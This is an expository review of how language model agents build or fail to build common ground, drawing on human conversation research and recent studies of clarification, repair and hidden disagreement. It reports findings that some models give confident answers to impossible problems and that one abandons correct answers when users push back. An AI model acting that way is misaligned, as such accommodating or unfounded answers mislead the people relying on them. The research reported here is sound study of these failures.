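# How Language Model Agents Establish or Fail to Establish Common Ground

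## What common ground is and how people build and repair it

A language model agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as searching the web, running code, booking a room or writing to someone. Developers often put several agents on one job, and the agents coordinate mostly by sending each other text. People who work together rely on common ground, which is the knowledge, assumptions, goals and commitments that the people in a conversation believe they share. They maintain it, mostly without noticing, by checking that the other person has followed, asking when something is unclear, and going back over what went wrong. Experiments can test whether agents do the same with one another, using terms from the study of human conversation.

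*Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes two agents arranging a meeting. One sends the instruction "Schedule it for 2 PM", the other replies "Confirmed", and both book the meeting. Each wrongly assumes that they are in the same time zone. No error check would catch this, because the message arrived intact, the reply was sensible, and the booking went through. The mistake will probably go unnoticed until someone joins the video call and finds nobody else there.

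The exchange is a simple handoff, in which one agent passes a task, result or instruction to another. It ends in an undetected misunderstanding, a difference in interpretation that no party has noticed. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, uses the term in much the same way and considers a divergence most consequential when neither side recognises it. The second agent's reply also shows overconfident uptake, because the agent acted on the message without any evidence that it had understood the message.

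İnan and colleagues call the episode a failure of grounding, the joint process by which people establish that they have understood one another well enough for the purpose at hand. (In computer science, the word also refers to linking words to images or data.) More broadly, they argue that current agents act as if understanding and agreement were already in place, and that in some software frameworks a handoff passes on control of the task but not the context. The scheduling exchange illustrates the kind of failure to look for, but it is an invented example in a position paper that goes on to propose design changes, so it cannot show how often such failures happen.

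### Shared information and common ground

Both scheduling agents had the words "2 PM", but having the same information is not enough for common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty sends Fred and Barney separate emails saying that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she instead sends one email to both, each can see that the other has the news, and that the other can see this too. Fred can then ask Barney where the three of them should eat without explaining who the third person is.

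The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave this kind of sharing its best-known formal treatment. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, starts from common belief. Write *Eφ* for "everyone in the group believes *φ*". Then *φ* is common belief when all of the following hold:

*Eφ*, *EEφ*, *EEEφ*, and so on without end.

Something is common belief in a group when everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Common knowledge has the same structure, with "knows" in place of "believes", and is stronger because nobody can know something false. Two people can converse perfectly well even if a belief they share is false, such as that Napoleon was Greek.

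A proposition can be common ground without everyone believing it. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds mineral water, but he also knows which man she means, so he doesn't correct her. Stalnaker therefore defines common ground in terms of acceptance, which means treating something as true for some purpose. A proposition is common ground when all members of the group accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. Many writers use "mutual knowledge", "mutual belief" and "common knowledge" as loose synonyms for common ground. The differences matter only in formal work, where a theorem about one may not hold for the others.

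Common ground belongs to the group, but each member has only a private estimate of it, which Stalnaker calls the speaker's presuppositions. When the estimates differ, at least one person has a false belief, and Stalnaker calls the context defective. He remarks that a defective context "may go unnoticed". In his logic, when a group has a common belief, it is also common belief that they have it, but a group can lack a common belief without its being common belief that they lack it. In the scheduling case, one agent takes the meeting to be at 2 PM in, say, New York, and the other takes it to be at 2 PM in London. Each has a specific time in mind, so neither sees any missing information that might prompt a question.

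Sometimes a listener does notice a problem. If Alice asks "how old is he?" about Bob's baby daughter, Bob can correct her. If a false assumption doesn't matter to the conversation, he can go along with it, as with the martini. But suppose Alice says "she is the senior senator from California" with a vague wave towards several women. Bob can tell that she means someone in particular but not whom, so he can't just go along with what she said. He needs to make a clarification request, a question asked because a message is unclear, ambiguous or incomplete. An agent that had noticed the missing time zone would be in the same position.

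The endless series of beliefs has bothered psychologists. In *Common Ground*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Clark (2025) calculates that two people would need to check 30 propositions to cover just the first four levels, which contain 2, 4, 8 and 16 propositions. For ten people, the total passes 11,000. People don't make all these checks before meeting a friend. Clark prefers a solution that the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1969, in which common ground rests on a public basis and three conditions replace the endless series. For example, when two friends agree aloud to meet at noon, each has evidence that the agreement took place, the agreement indicates to each that both have this evidence, and it indicates to each that they will meet at noon.

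The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against the counting argument that a finite mind could represent the whole series in a short formula without verifying each line. It finds it harder to say whether anyone could have infinitely many beliefs, and it reads Lewis as avoiding that question by speaking of reasons to believe, which can continue forever without anyone thinking them through. Lewis's version is practical for software because we can check whether a transcript gives both agents reason to treat something as settled, without having to decide whether a language model believes anything. The scheduling transcript gives neither agent reason to treat the time zone as settled.

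### Why more acknowledgements do not help

No number of acknowledgements can establish common knowledge, so having the first agent confirm the confirmation would not be enough. The proof comes from the theory of distributed computing.

The proof uses a puzzle that *Common knowledge revisited* traces to Gray in 1978. Two generals will win if they attack together, but neither will risk attacking alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may not get through. General A sends word to attack at dawn. If the messenger arrives, B knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A will not attack. B therefore sends an acknowledgement. If it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B cannot tell whether it arrived, so B does not know that A knows. A third message can settle B's doubt, but A cannot tell whether that message arrived. Halpern and Moses (1990) explain in *Knowledge and common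 knowledge in a distributed environment* that each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, so a finite exchange never reaches every level.

They proved that generals whose plan guarantees a joint attack must have common knowledge of the attack when they attack, and that communication cannot produce common knowledge when delivery is not guaranteed. So no plan can guarantee a joint attack. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that this holds even if every messenger gets through, because the possibility of losing one is enough to prevent common knowledge.

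The theorem is about guarantees, and people can arrange lunch by text message because they settle for less than certainty. The theorem is also about delivery, but the scheduling agents had no delivery problem. A perfect channel would have carried the same two messages and led to the same bad result. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication treats a message as a signal for the receiver to reconstruct. Abbaschian objects that two parties can receive an identical signal with complete accuracy and still give it different meanings. Delivery receipts and retries don't solve this problem.

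People aim instead for the grounding criterion, which is less demanding than common knowledge. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) says that speaker and listeners try to reach the mutual belief that the listeners have understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Mutual belief can be mistaken, while common knowledge cannot, and the amount of evidence people need depends on how much a misunderstanding would matter. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of Don and Michael arranging to meet at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when Michael arrives, Don needs little evidence that Michael has got the time right.

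In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) propose a strength of evidence principle, which says that people expect each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before it. This explains why people don't acknowledge each other's acknowledgements forever, even though B's "uh huh" is itself an utterance that A must show he has understood. In one of their recordings, a speaker gives a book number, "F six two", the listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener says "thanks very much". The speaker accepts the full repetition with just a "yes", and the listener accepts the "yes" simply by moving on. Moving on needs no acknowledgement, so the process stops. It rarely takes more than two or three rounds.

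This is consistent with the generals' theorem, since some doubt remains when the speakers stop. They stop once that doubt no longer matters to them, which works as long as they judge the stakes correctly and in roughly the same way. Clark and Brennan mention a father explaining a machine to his five-year-old son, who thinks he has understood long before his father thinks so. An agent that receives one part of a larger task may well be in the child's position, since it may not know what that part is for.

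### Presentation and acceptance

Clark and Schaefer divide every contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, A puts forward an utterance for B to consider. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence of having understood it, and A takes that evidence as good enough. On their account, A has not asked, told or promised anything until both phases are over, whereas the standard view holds that a speaker asks a question by uttering it.

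Their first example comes from a collection of British conversations. A man asks how much time off someone named Norman gets. His listener says "pardon". He repeats the question, and the listener says "oh, only Friday and Monday", to which the man replies "m". The question did not succeed the first time because the listener missed it. It arguably did not succeed the second time either, because the man could not yet tell how the listener had taken it. An answer of "about six hundred pounds a month" would have shown a misunderstanding, and the two would have needed several more turns to sort it out. They can both treat the question as asked only once the man accepts the actual answer.

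"Pardon" also tells the speaker what kind of trouble there is. Clark and Schaefer distinguish four states a listener may be in with respect to an utterance:

- State 0: the listener did not notice it.
- State 1: the listener noticed it but did not hear it correctly.
- State 2: the listener heard it correctly but did not understand it.
- State 3: the listener understood what the speaker meant.

The listener moved from state 1 to state 3 on the Norman question. The second scheduling agent was in state 2, or at best understood part of the message, but replied as if it were in state 3.

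Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence that B can offer, roughly from weakest to strongest. B can keep paying attention, start the next relevant contribution (such as by answering a question), acknowledge the utterance (with a nod or "uh huh"), demonstrate understanding (such as by paraphrasing), or display the utterance by repeating some or all of it word for word. How much evidence is enough depends on the content. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time, because a single wrong digit makes a number useless.

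The ranking should be applied with care to machines that exchange text. Verbatim repetition, at the top of the scale, is strong evidence against mishearing, but written text already prevents most mishearing. "Confirmed" is an acknowledgement, in the middle of the scale, yet "2 PM, confirmed" would have been no better, because it shows only that B received the words. A paraphrase such as "Booked for 2 PM London time, which is 9 AM for you" ranks one step below repetition but would have exposed the problem at once. To show how it interpreted the message, B has to say something that A did not.

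People give this evidence often. In the same British recordings, a new turn began after a median of 13 words. When somebody held the floor for 30 words or more, the listener acknowledged them after a median of nine words. Clark and Schaefer suggest that people talk in pieces of this size because checking each word would take too long, while checking too seldom would let misunderstandings build up before anyone could fix them. The transcripts omit eye contact and gestures such as nods, so the true rate of feedback was presumably higher. The recordings are also of casual talk around universities, and Clark and Schaefer expect people working on a task together to require stronger evidence.

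### Least collaborative effort

Clark and Brennan argue that people rely on this checking because formulating a perfect message in the first place often takes more work overall. In their account, people minimise the total work that both sides do between the start of a contribution and its acceptance, which they call the principle of least collaborative effort. Older accounts held that speakers should make only as much effort as they need to be understood, and assumed that they could work out alone how much that was. In conversation, however, speakers are short of time, make mistakes, and often do not know enough about the listener to choose the right words.

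Speakers save effort by counting on listeners to object, which explains several habits that otherwise look careless. When speakers are unsure of a name, they say it with a rising tone and wait. In one recording, a speaker mentions "a man called Annegra?" and his listener supplies "Allegra". Speakers also give an address in pieces, pausing for a "yes" after each one. Partners who refer to the same thing repeatedly shorten their descriptions as they go.

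So a vague instruction is not in itself a mistake. İnan and colleagues describe ambiguity as a resource that people can use when misunderstandings are easy to repair. A manager can say "2 PM" to an assistant down the hall because the assistant knows the office hours and, if the other party is abroad, will ask which time zone is meant. Problems arise when one side leaves out details and the other neither fills them in nor asks. Language models have learned from human writing, so there is little reason to expect them to leave out less than people do, though they may or may not be as quick to object.

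### How people repair misunderstandings

Repair is the detection and correction of a problem in speaking, hearing or understanding. In 1977, the conversation analysts Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks gave the basic classification, which depends on who raises the problem. In self-initiated repair, the speaker raises it, usually in mid-sentence. The man who asked about Norman, for example, began "is it", stopped, and started over with "how much". In other-initiated repair, the listener raises it, for example by saying "pardon". People strongly prefer to catch and fix their own slips. Clark and Brennan explain this by effort, since speakers who correct themselves need no extra turns, while repair started by the listener requires at least one extra turn from each person.

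There are three opportunities for repair, which come in a fixed order, and Clark and Schaefer's recordings contain all of them. The speaker can make the repair within his own turn, and the listener can make it immediately afterwards. If neither does, the speaker has another chance once the listener has responded, because the response shows how the listener understood him. In one recording, a man asks who "evaluates" a property, and the woman he is talking to says that the surveyor does. "No," he says, "I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". Neither had noticed a problem until she answered. People catch many misunderstandings this way that would otherwise go undetected, but only when the response has enough content to reveal them. The second scheduling agent's "Confirmed" had too little content for that, so the first agent had a chance to correct it but no evidence of a misunderstanding.

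The best evidence on how often listeners initiate repair comes from Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*. They filmed informal conversation among families and friends in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Icelandic, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. To keep talkative people from dominating the sample, they took ten-minute segments from as many conversations as they could. Researchers who worked on the individual languages coded every case of other-initiated repair with a common scheme, after testing their agreement on a shared set of English data. In 48.5 hours of conversation they found 2,053 cases, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Leaving aside repeated attempts at the same problem, 95 per cent of repairs began within about four minutes of the previous one.

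Three kinds of request made up 92 per cent of cases on average, and all 12 languages had all three:

- An open request signals trouble without saying where it lies: "Huh?"
- A restricted request picks out the part that needs fixing: "Who?"
- A restricted offer proposes an interpretation and asks for confirmation: "She had a boy?"

Listeners tended to make the most specific request they could, and fell back on an open one such as "Huh?" when they had little choice, even though saying "Huh?" every time would have left more of the work to the speaker. The researchers estimated that a request had a 39 per cent chance of being open in ordinary conditions, and a 76 to 78 per cent chance when there was noise, when people talked over each other, or when the listener was busy with something else. Specific requests shift work from the speaker to the listener, who has to locate the problem and perhaps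 guess the answer. They also keep the interruption short. On average, a request and its answer together were about as long as the turn they repaired.

For the scheduling agents, a restricted offer would have been "2 PM London time?", a four-word question of a kind people ordinarily ask.

The figure of one repair per 1.4 minutes has limits as a benchmark. It counts only the problems that listeners noticed and raised, so it leaves out misunderstandings that nobody noticed and speakers' corrections of themselves. It also comes from relaxed talk at home, often over food or a game. A rate per minute makes little sense for agents, so a comparison would have to count repairs per message or per task. The more useful findings are probably that people ask for clarification very often and usually ask about something specific.

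### What text between agents lacks and what it preserves

People developed all of these habits in spoken conversation. Clark and Brennan argue that people ground differently in different media because each medium makes some techniques easy and others hard or impossible. They list eight features that a medium may have, and the table gives their ratings for face-to-face talk and email. The last column applies their definitions to the usual arrangement between agents, in which one agent finishes a message before the other reads any of it.

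| Feature | Meaning | Face to face | Email | Text between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | The parties share the same surroundings | Yes | No | No, though they may share files |
| Visibility | They can see each other | Yes | No | No |
| Audibility | They can hear each other | Yes | No | No |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives as the sender produces it | Yes | No | Usually no |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | No | Usually no |
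| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Yes | No | Yes for two agents in strict alternation, not for many in parallel |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over a message | No | Yes | Yes, if the receiver has the record |
| Revisability | The sender can change a message before sending it | No | Yes | Yes |

By this reckoning, agents communicate like people exchanging letters. The biggest loss is continued attention, which Clark and Brennan call the most basic form of positive evidence. A speaker who sees a puzzled face can stop mid-sentence, but an agent that sends a long briefing can't tell whether the other agent understands it until that agent has read all of it and perhaps acted on it. The recipient has no chance to say "yes" every nine words. In conversation, people can also learn something from even a short pause before "sure", whereas Clark and Brennan observe that people using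 email don't even notice delays that would cripple a conversation. If the second scheduling agent had spent a long time weighing two readings of "2 PM", its "Confirmed" would have looked the same.

The theory predicts that when starting a repair is hard for the receiver, sensible senders should put more work into the message beforehand. This takes little effort in text, where specifying "London time" adds only two words. But a sender can spell out only the ambiguities it has noticed, and the first agent did not see "2 PM" as ambiguous. İnan and colleagues also object to message formats that try to settle every assumption in advance, which they call brittle and overly expensive.

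Agents have an advantage over people talking because they can reread the exact words at any time. Noise, overlapping talk and divided attention made open requests much more likely in all the languages Dingemanse studied, and written messages are largely free of the first two. One should therefore expect agents to say "Huh?" far less often than people do, and should not count this as a failing. Restricted requests and offers are a fairer test of how agents repair misunderstandings, since questions about who, which one and whose time zone come up in writing as much as in speech. Clark and Brennan note that even a third party can review a written message later, which makes agents' conversations unusually easy to audit. But the record contains what the agents wrote and may not show how they understood it, so a complete log of the scheduling exchange would be two short lines with no visible fault.

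Clark distinguishes personal common ground, which comes from experiences people have had together, especially conversations, from communal common ground, which comes from belonging to the same group, such as dentists or French speakers. He thinks chatbots have little of either with people, because they have no biography and the only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with its users is that of English speakers. Two agents running on the same model have nearly identical general knowledge, but neither knows what the other has learned from a user unless somebody passes it on. When a handoff transfers the task but not the conversation, the receiving agent lacks the personal common ground that the first agent built with the user, and may not know what "it" refers to in "Schedule it for 2 PM".

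Delegation often runs through several agents in a row. An orchestrator agent divides a task among subagents, which may pass on parts of their own. Abbaschian imagines such a chain in government. A head of state asks an AI assistant to prepare correspondence to the defence ministry, without saying whether the aim is to prepare for an action or to order it, because this seems obvious to the speaker. The assistant chooses the more serious reading. The ministry's assistant then reads the letter as a directive, though it might have been a query, since the two are nearly identical in official prose. Finally, the minister reads an unhedged summary and takes the lack of hedging for urgency. People make and correct misreadings like these every day, but no one in this chain has an opportunity to repair them. Abbaschian analyses only a single exchange between two parties, and does not address how errors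 grow along a chain.

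## How often models check understanding, compared with people

Researchers compare models with people by counting grounding acts, which are utterances that check or show understanding, such as acknowledgements, clarification requests and corrections. Early studies replaced one person in a two-person conversation with a model, rather than pairing two models.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 100 written conversations from each of three collections. In these, people offer emotional support to someone in difficulty, teachers help learners of English, or people try to persuade others to give to charity. Each conversation has an expert, such as the teacher. For each message the expert wrote, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and an instruction, such as to play a therapist, and had it write the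 next message in the expert's place.

GPT-4 then labelled three acts in both versions: clarification requests, follow-up questions (which ask for more about something already understood) and acknowledgements (only messages that did nothing else). Its labels matched the researchers' own well, with an average F1 score of 0.89 out of 1. F1 combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of true cases found.

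On average, the model's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. The table gives the percentage of messages with each act.

| Act | Support: people | Support: GPT-3.5 | Teaching: people | Teaching: GPT-3.5 | Persuasion: people | Persuasion: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 11.6 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 | 1.1 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
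| Clarification request | 3.1 | 0 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the setting. When the model acted as a teacher, it asked about as many follow-up questions as people did. The headline figure also looks a little high. Shaikh and colleagues report drops of 64 per cent for follow-ups and 83 per cent for acknowledgements, but averaging the drops in the table gives about 48 and 76 per cent. The result doesn't support an estimate more precise than "roughly three quarters".

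Most of the missing acts had little to do with misunderstanding. One of the researchers read 160 cases in which the human supporter had used a grounding act and the model had not. The most common omission, at 44 per cent, was an empathetic acknowledgement, and only about one in six omissions was a clarification request. For agents that pass work to each other, the missing clarification requests matter far more than the missing empathy.

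The researchers also measured whether the model used these acts at the same points as people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is complete agreement. The model's agreement with people averaged about 11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and almost 0 for clarification requests. On the same scale, two people's agreement with each other in the emotional-support conversations was about 37.5, so people often disagree about when to ask, but much less than the model disagreed with them.

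The design probably makes the model look better than it is, because the context always contained the human expert's earlier messages. The model benefited from questions a person had already asked and never had to continue a conversation after its own wrong guesses.

### Does training suppress grounding acts?

Shaikh and colleagues suspected that the gap comes from how developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, a model learns from examples of requests and good answers. In preference training, it learns to write the kind of response that raters preferred. Raters usually judge a single reply without seeing how the conversation would have continued, and a full answer tends to look more helpful than a question. A model trained on these preferences might learn to answer without checking that it has understood.

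To test this, they trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and repeated the emotional-support experiment at ten points during instruction tuning and ten during preference training. Instruction tuning made no measurable difference to how well the model agreed with people about where to place grounding acts. During preference training, agreement fell steadily for all three acts, with correlations between agreement and training progress of −0.70 to −0.89.

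That result concerns the placement of grounding acts, and their frequency did not change in a consistent direction. Between the two stages, follow-up questions fell from 20 to 16 per cent of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12 to 19 per cent, and clarification requests stayed below 1 per cent. Llama 7B models trained on real human preferences fit the hypothesis better. Their grounding acts became 7 or 12 per cent less frequent on average, depending on the training method, and their agreement with people dropped by about 40 per cent. This fall in frequency is still small compared with the gap between GPT-3.5 and people.

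The preference data for the Mistral experiment do contain the suspected bias against questions, which appeared in 13.8 per cent of the preferred responses and 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions did not solve the problem. The share of its messages with follow-up questions rose to 42 per cent, well above the human 28 per cent, but its clarification requests came in the right places no more often than chance.

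Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) add indirect support in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They also blame the practice of rating single replies. They had simulated users answer a model's clarifying question, then rated the question by whether the model's next reply gave each user the answer they wanted. Three small models trained on these ratings scored 4 to 5 per cent higher on factual questions than the same models trained on ratings of single replies. So the way developers collect preferences affects how well models clarify, though this doesn't prove that the usual way caused models' habit of presuming.

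If training discourages models from asking questions but leaves them able to see ambiguity, they should recognise ambiguity that they don't act on. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found roughly this in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?" when there are several film versions. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When asked only to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so in only about 5 per cent of their replies. But most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their success at identifying ambiguity partly reflects a general tendency to call questions ambiguous. Su and Cardie attribute the lack of clarifying questions to training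 rewards, but they didn't compare models before and after training.

Other evidence also suggests that models register ambiguity in some form. *Generation Space Size* (2025) tested EigenScore, a measure of how open-ended a prompt is for a given model, and found that it predicted both which prompts were ambiguous and which of those led the model to ask a question. However, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that having models reason first on vague programming requests improved their code but did not reliably make them ask more questions.

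Preference training probably worsens the timing of grounding acts, but the evidence that it greatly reduces their number is weaker. The direct experiments all used models of about seven billion parameters and preference data from around 2023, so it is unclear how far the explanation applies to the much larger models of 2026.

### Who starts repair in real use

Logs of real use avoid the artificial step of handing a model someone else's conversation. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied two sets of conversations between people and OpenAI models, WildChat and Bing Chat, and compared them with MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. They sorted grounding acts into three groups:

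- Advancing acts build on what the other party said as though it were clear. They include the expected next turn, an acknowledgement, or a follow-up such as a request for a longer story.
- Disambiguating acts reduce the risk when understanding is uncertain. A participant can ask for or volunteer a clarification, or can "overrespond" by supplying more than the other party asked for.
- Addressing acts deal with a failure. A user can correct the misunderstanding (a repair), put the request in other words (a reformulation), or abandon the session and start again (a restart).

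Users did most of the repairing. Repairs and reformulations made up about 23 per cent of their turns with models, against 7 per cent with human assistants. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7 per cent of sessions retried something the user had attempted in the previous half hour. A WildChat user's turn had a 12 per cent chance of dealing with a failure at the start, and a 30 per cent chance if the previous turn had also dealt with one. One failure may cause the next, or some requests may just be hard and some users difficult to satisfy.

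The best-known finding is that models clarified in 2 per cent of turns, while the people using them clarified in 6 per cent. But users have a different role in the conversation. The human assistants in MultiWOZ, who have the same role as the models, also clarified in only 2 per cent of turns. These logs therefore give no sign that models ask for clarification less often than people in the same role. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ between collections, and because GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns and its hand-labelled test contained only seven clarifications.

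The clearer difference is that models overrespond instead of checking. They did so in 45 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for human assistants. A long reply that covers several readings of a request can replace a question when a person is there to pick out the useful part, but it is riskier in a handoff, where the receiving agent may act on the whole reply. The models also produced many acknowledgements, often by repeating the request, which reverses the 2023 pattern. At least some of that change comes from different definitions, since the earlier count excluded any message that went on to do something else after acknowledging.

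The researchers built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening prompts from the WildChat logs. They trained a small model to predict from a prompt alone how the user would continue, and kept the prompts on which it was right and most confident. If the small model predicted a failure or a need to disambiguate, the model under test should ask for clarification. If it predicted that the user would build on the reply, the model under test should ask a follow-up question. For the remaining prompts, the model under test should ask nothing.

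Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 per cent accuracy, below the 33 per cent the researchers give for random guessing. They were right 96 per cent of the time when no question was needed and about 2 per cent of the time otherwise. A program that never asked questions would score about 24 per cent, so the benchmark mainly shows that these models almost never open with a question.

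It is harder to say whether the models should have asked. The predictor did only modestly better than chance on ordinary prompts, scoring 0.61 where guessing would score 0.5. Some prompts, such as a piece of code with no instruction, plainly need a clarifying question. Others, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", have a useful general answer, and a user who follows up after reading it hasn't necessarily been misunderstood.

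Leaving repair to the user works only if the model responds sensibly when the user attempts it. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models about 5,100 maths problems, half of them impossible to answer because information was missing or faulty. The models handled at most 45 per cent of the impossible problems properly, and often mentioned the problem but gave an answer anyway. The researchers then challenged each answer in three ways: "Are you sure?", a question about the specific answer, and "Shouldn't it be 36?", where 36 was always wrong. These resemble, respectively, the open requests, restricted requests and restricted offers that people use in conversation.

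GPT-4o kept its wrong answers more than 70 per cent of the time, whichever challenge it received. A DeepSeek model, by contrast, abandoned between 31 and 43 per cent of its correct answers to solvable problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98 per cent of its correct answers to solvable problems, but when it had wrongly answered an impossible one, its rate of correction fell to 13 per cent if the challenge suggested 36 as the answer. Nobody gave people the same challenges, so the experiment shows that the models differ widely but not how far they fall short of a human partner. An agent that corrects another agent can't assume that the correction will take effect.

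### Working with and without a shared view

A joint task with a correct result reveals whether the two sides understood each other, which counts from conversation don't. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, adapted a puzzle from research on human pairs. A helper can see a target pattern made of four pieces. A worker has 24 pieces, many alike, and cannot see the target, so the helper has to describe each piece and where it goes. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 by text chat on a practice puzzle and four more. Half the people were helpers and half were workers. In half the pairs, the helper received a picture of the worker's progress with each message, while in the rest the helper received only text.

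Human pairs in the earlier research made up for losing the shared view by talking more, with more confirmations and requests for clarification, but pairs with GPT-4.1 did not. Without the shared view, they solved significantly fewer puzzles and used about as many words. When a person was directing the model, the model asked for clarification and the person made repairs significantly less often. Acceptances such as "done" made up much of the exchange. Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition.

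Some fall in repairs would follow from losing the picture, because people can't repair a mistake they can't see. That does not explain why the pairs failed to ask more questions when they needed them more. The transcripts suggest that asking did not help. When one worker asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the worker's progress and moved on to the next piece without asking for a description. In another exchange, a person told it to rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction when the same piece came up in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues speculate that people gave up on clarification because the model did not build on it.

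The people adapted more than the model. They took up labels that GPT-4.1 had introduced, such as "ID 18", while the model kept repeating full descriptions of pieces long after a short name would have been enough. The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, used one model from 2025, and tested no human pairs. The earlier human work it relies on also included spoken tasks, in which a quick check takes less effort than typing one.

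GPT-4.1 and its partners checked understanding least in the condition without the picture. Agents usually work in a similar condition, since they receive a report that a task is done and often can't see the result themselves.

### Detecting agreement that is only apparent

As a separate safeguard, a model could read a finished dialogue and notice that the parties misunderstood each other. This is difficult because a misunderstanding that neither party detects leaves few signs in the dialogue. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging it. The lead means an old system written in the Lua language, but the engineer spends a week on the modern PyTorch. Their conversation contains no hesitation or contradiction.

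To score detection, the researchers needed dialogues whose hidden disagreements they already knew. For each dialogue, they had GPT-5.4 invent two colleagues with public roles, private goals and unstated assumptions, and build specific differences between them. GPT-5.4 then wrote a conversation in which the two reached agreement without openly debating those differences. The test set has 300 such dialogues.

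They tried two methods of detecting disagreements. In direct prompting, a model reads the dialogue and lists possible disagreements. In the other method, the model writes multiple-choice questions, and another model answers each question once as each colleague, using that colleague's private information. If the two answers differ, a judge model checks whether the difference is real.

The best direct score was an F1 of 33.8 per cent, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine models improved with multiple-choice questions, and GPT-5.4 scored highest at 49.5 per cent. Most of the planted disagreements concerned matters such as scope, procedure, or what would count as success. Only 24 per cent involved a term with two meanings, so ambiguous wording was not the main obstacle.

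When the researchers gave the detecting model the colleagues' private goals and assumptions, GPT-5.4's score rose to 82 per cent and the small Qwen3-8B's rose from 28 to 76 per cent, well above any larger model's score without that information. This is partly unsurprising, since the private information nearly contains the answer, but it suggests that questioning each party separately would help more than reading the transcripts more cleverly. Agents are unusually well suited to such questioning because a developer can easily ask each one the same question, with that agent's own context.

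Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write better diagnostic questions for pairs and teams of agents, and had the agents discuss further whenever their answers differed. On HiddenBench, a test of group decisions in which agents hold different information, the trained questioner raised the score of ordinary Qwen3-8B teams from 24.6 to 35.4 per cent and that of GPT-5.4 teams by 7.6 points. Telling the Qwen3-8B agents to reconsider whether they disagreed prompted more discussion but raised their score only to 26.2 per cent. So the agents had differences that ordinary discussion had left unresolved, and a general instruction to look for them was not enough to bring them out.

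People also leave disagreements undiscovered. In 18 real working meetings with 43 participants, the trained model's questions exposed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that had not come up and that the participants confirmed were genuine. So although human conversation is a useful standard for how to check understanding, it is a poor standard for how much disagreement should stay hidden in a well-run exchange.

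### What the counts can tell us about agents

Apart from the trials with agent teams, all of this evidence comes from conversations between people, conversations between a person and a model, or written imitations of them. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) cites a survey of 448 papers that found few methods for evaluating grounding in interactions with language models. Grounding between agents could well be worse than grounding between a person and a model, because users in the logs noticed failures and pressed for corrections, and a second model in the user's place may not.

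Models also assigned most of the labels: GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-4o-mini for the logs and GPT-5.2 for the puzzles. These models can recognise the form of a question fairly well. It is harder for them to tell whether the question addressed the source of the confusion, and the counts do not measure this.

A low count of checks does not by itself show misunderstanding. In the puzzles with a shared view, people working from GPT-4.1's instructions asked for clarification less as they went on, as grounding theory predicts for partners who understand each other better. Grounding acts also declined without the shared view, but those pairs kept making mistakes. A high count can also mislead. *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that people who answer a model's clarifying questions may feel better understood and so check its answer less carefully, even when it contains errors.

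## Whether agents ask when an instruction is incomplete

Researchers can test whether an agent asks necessary questions by taking an instruction they know is complete and removing or blurring one of its requirements. They then know that a question about that requirement is needed, which they couldn't learn just by counting the questions in a conversation. They let the agent ask about the gap and score its work against the original instruction. The same agent also attempts the task with the full instruction, and the difference between the two scores shows how much the gap lowered its performance.

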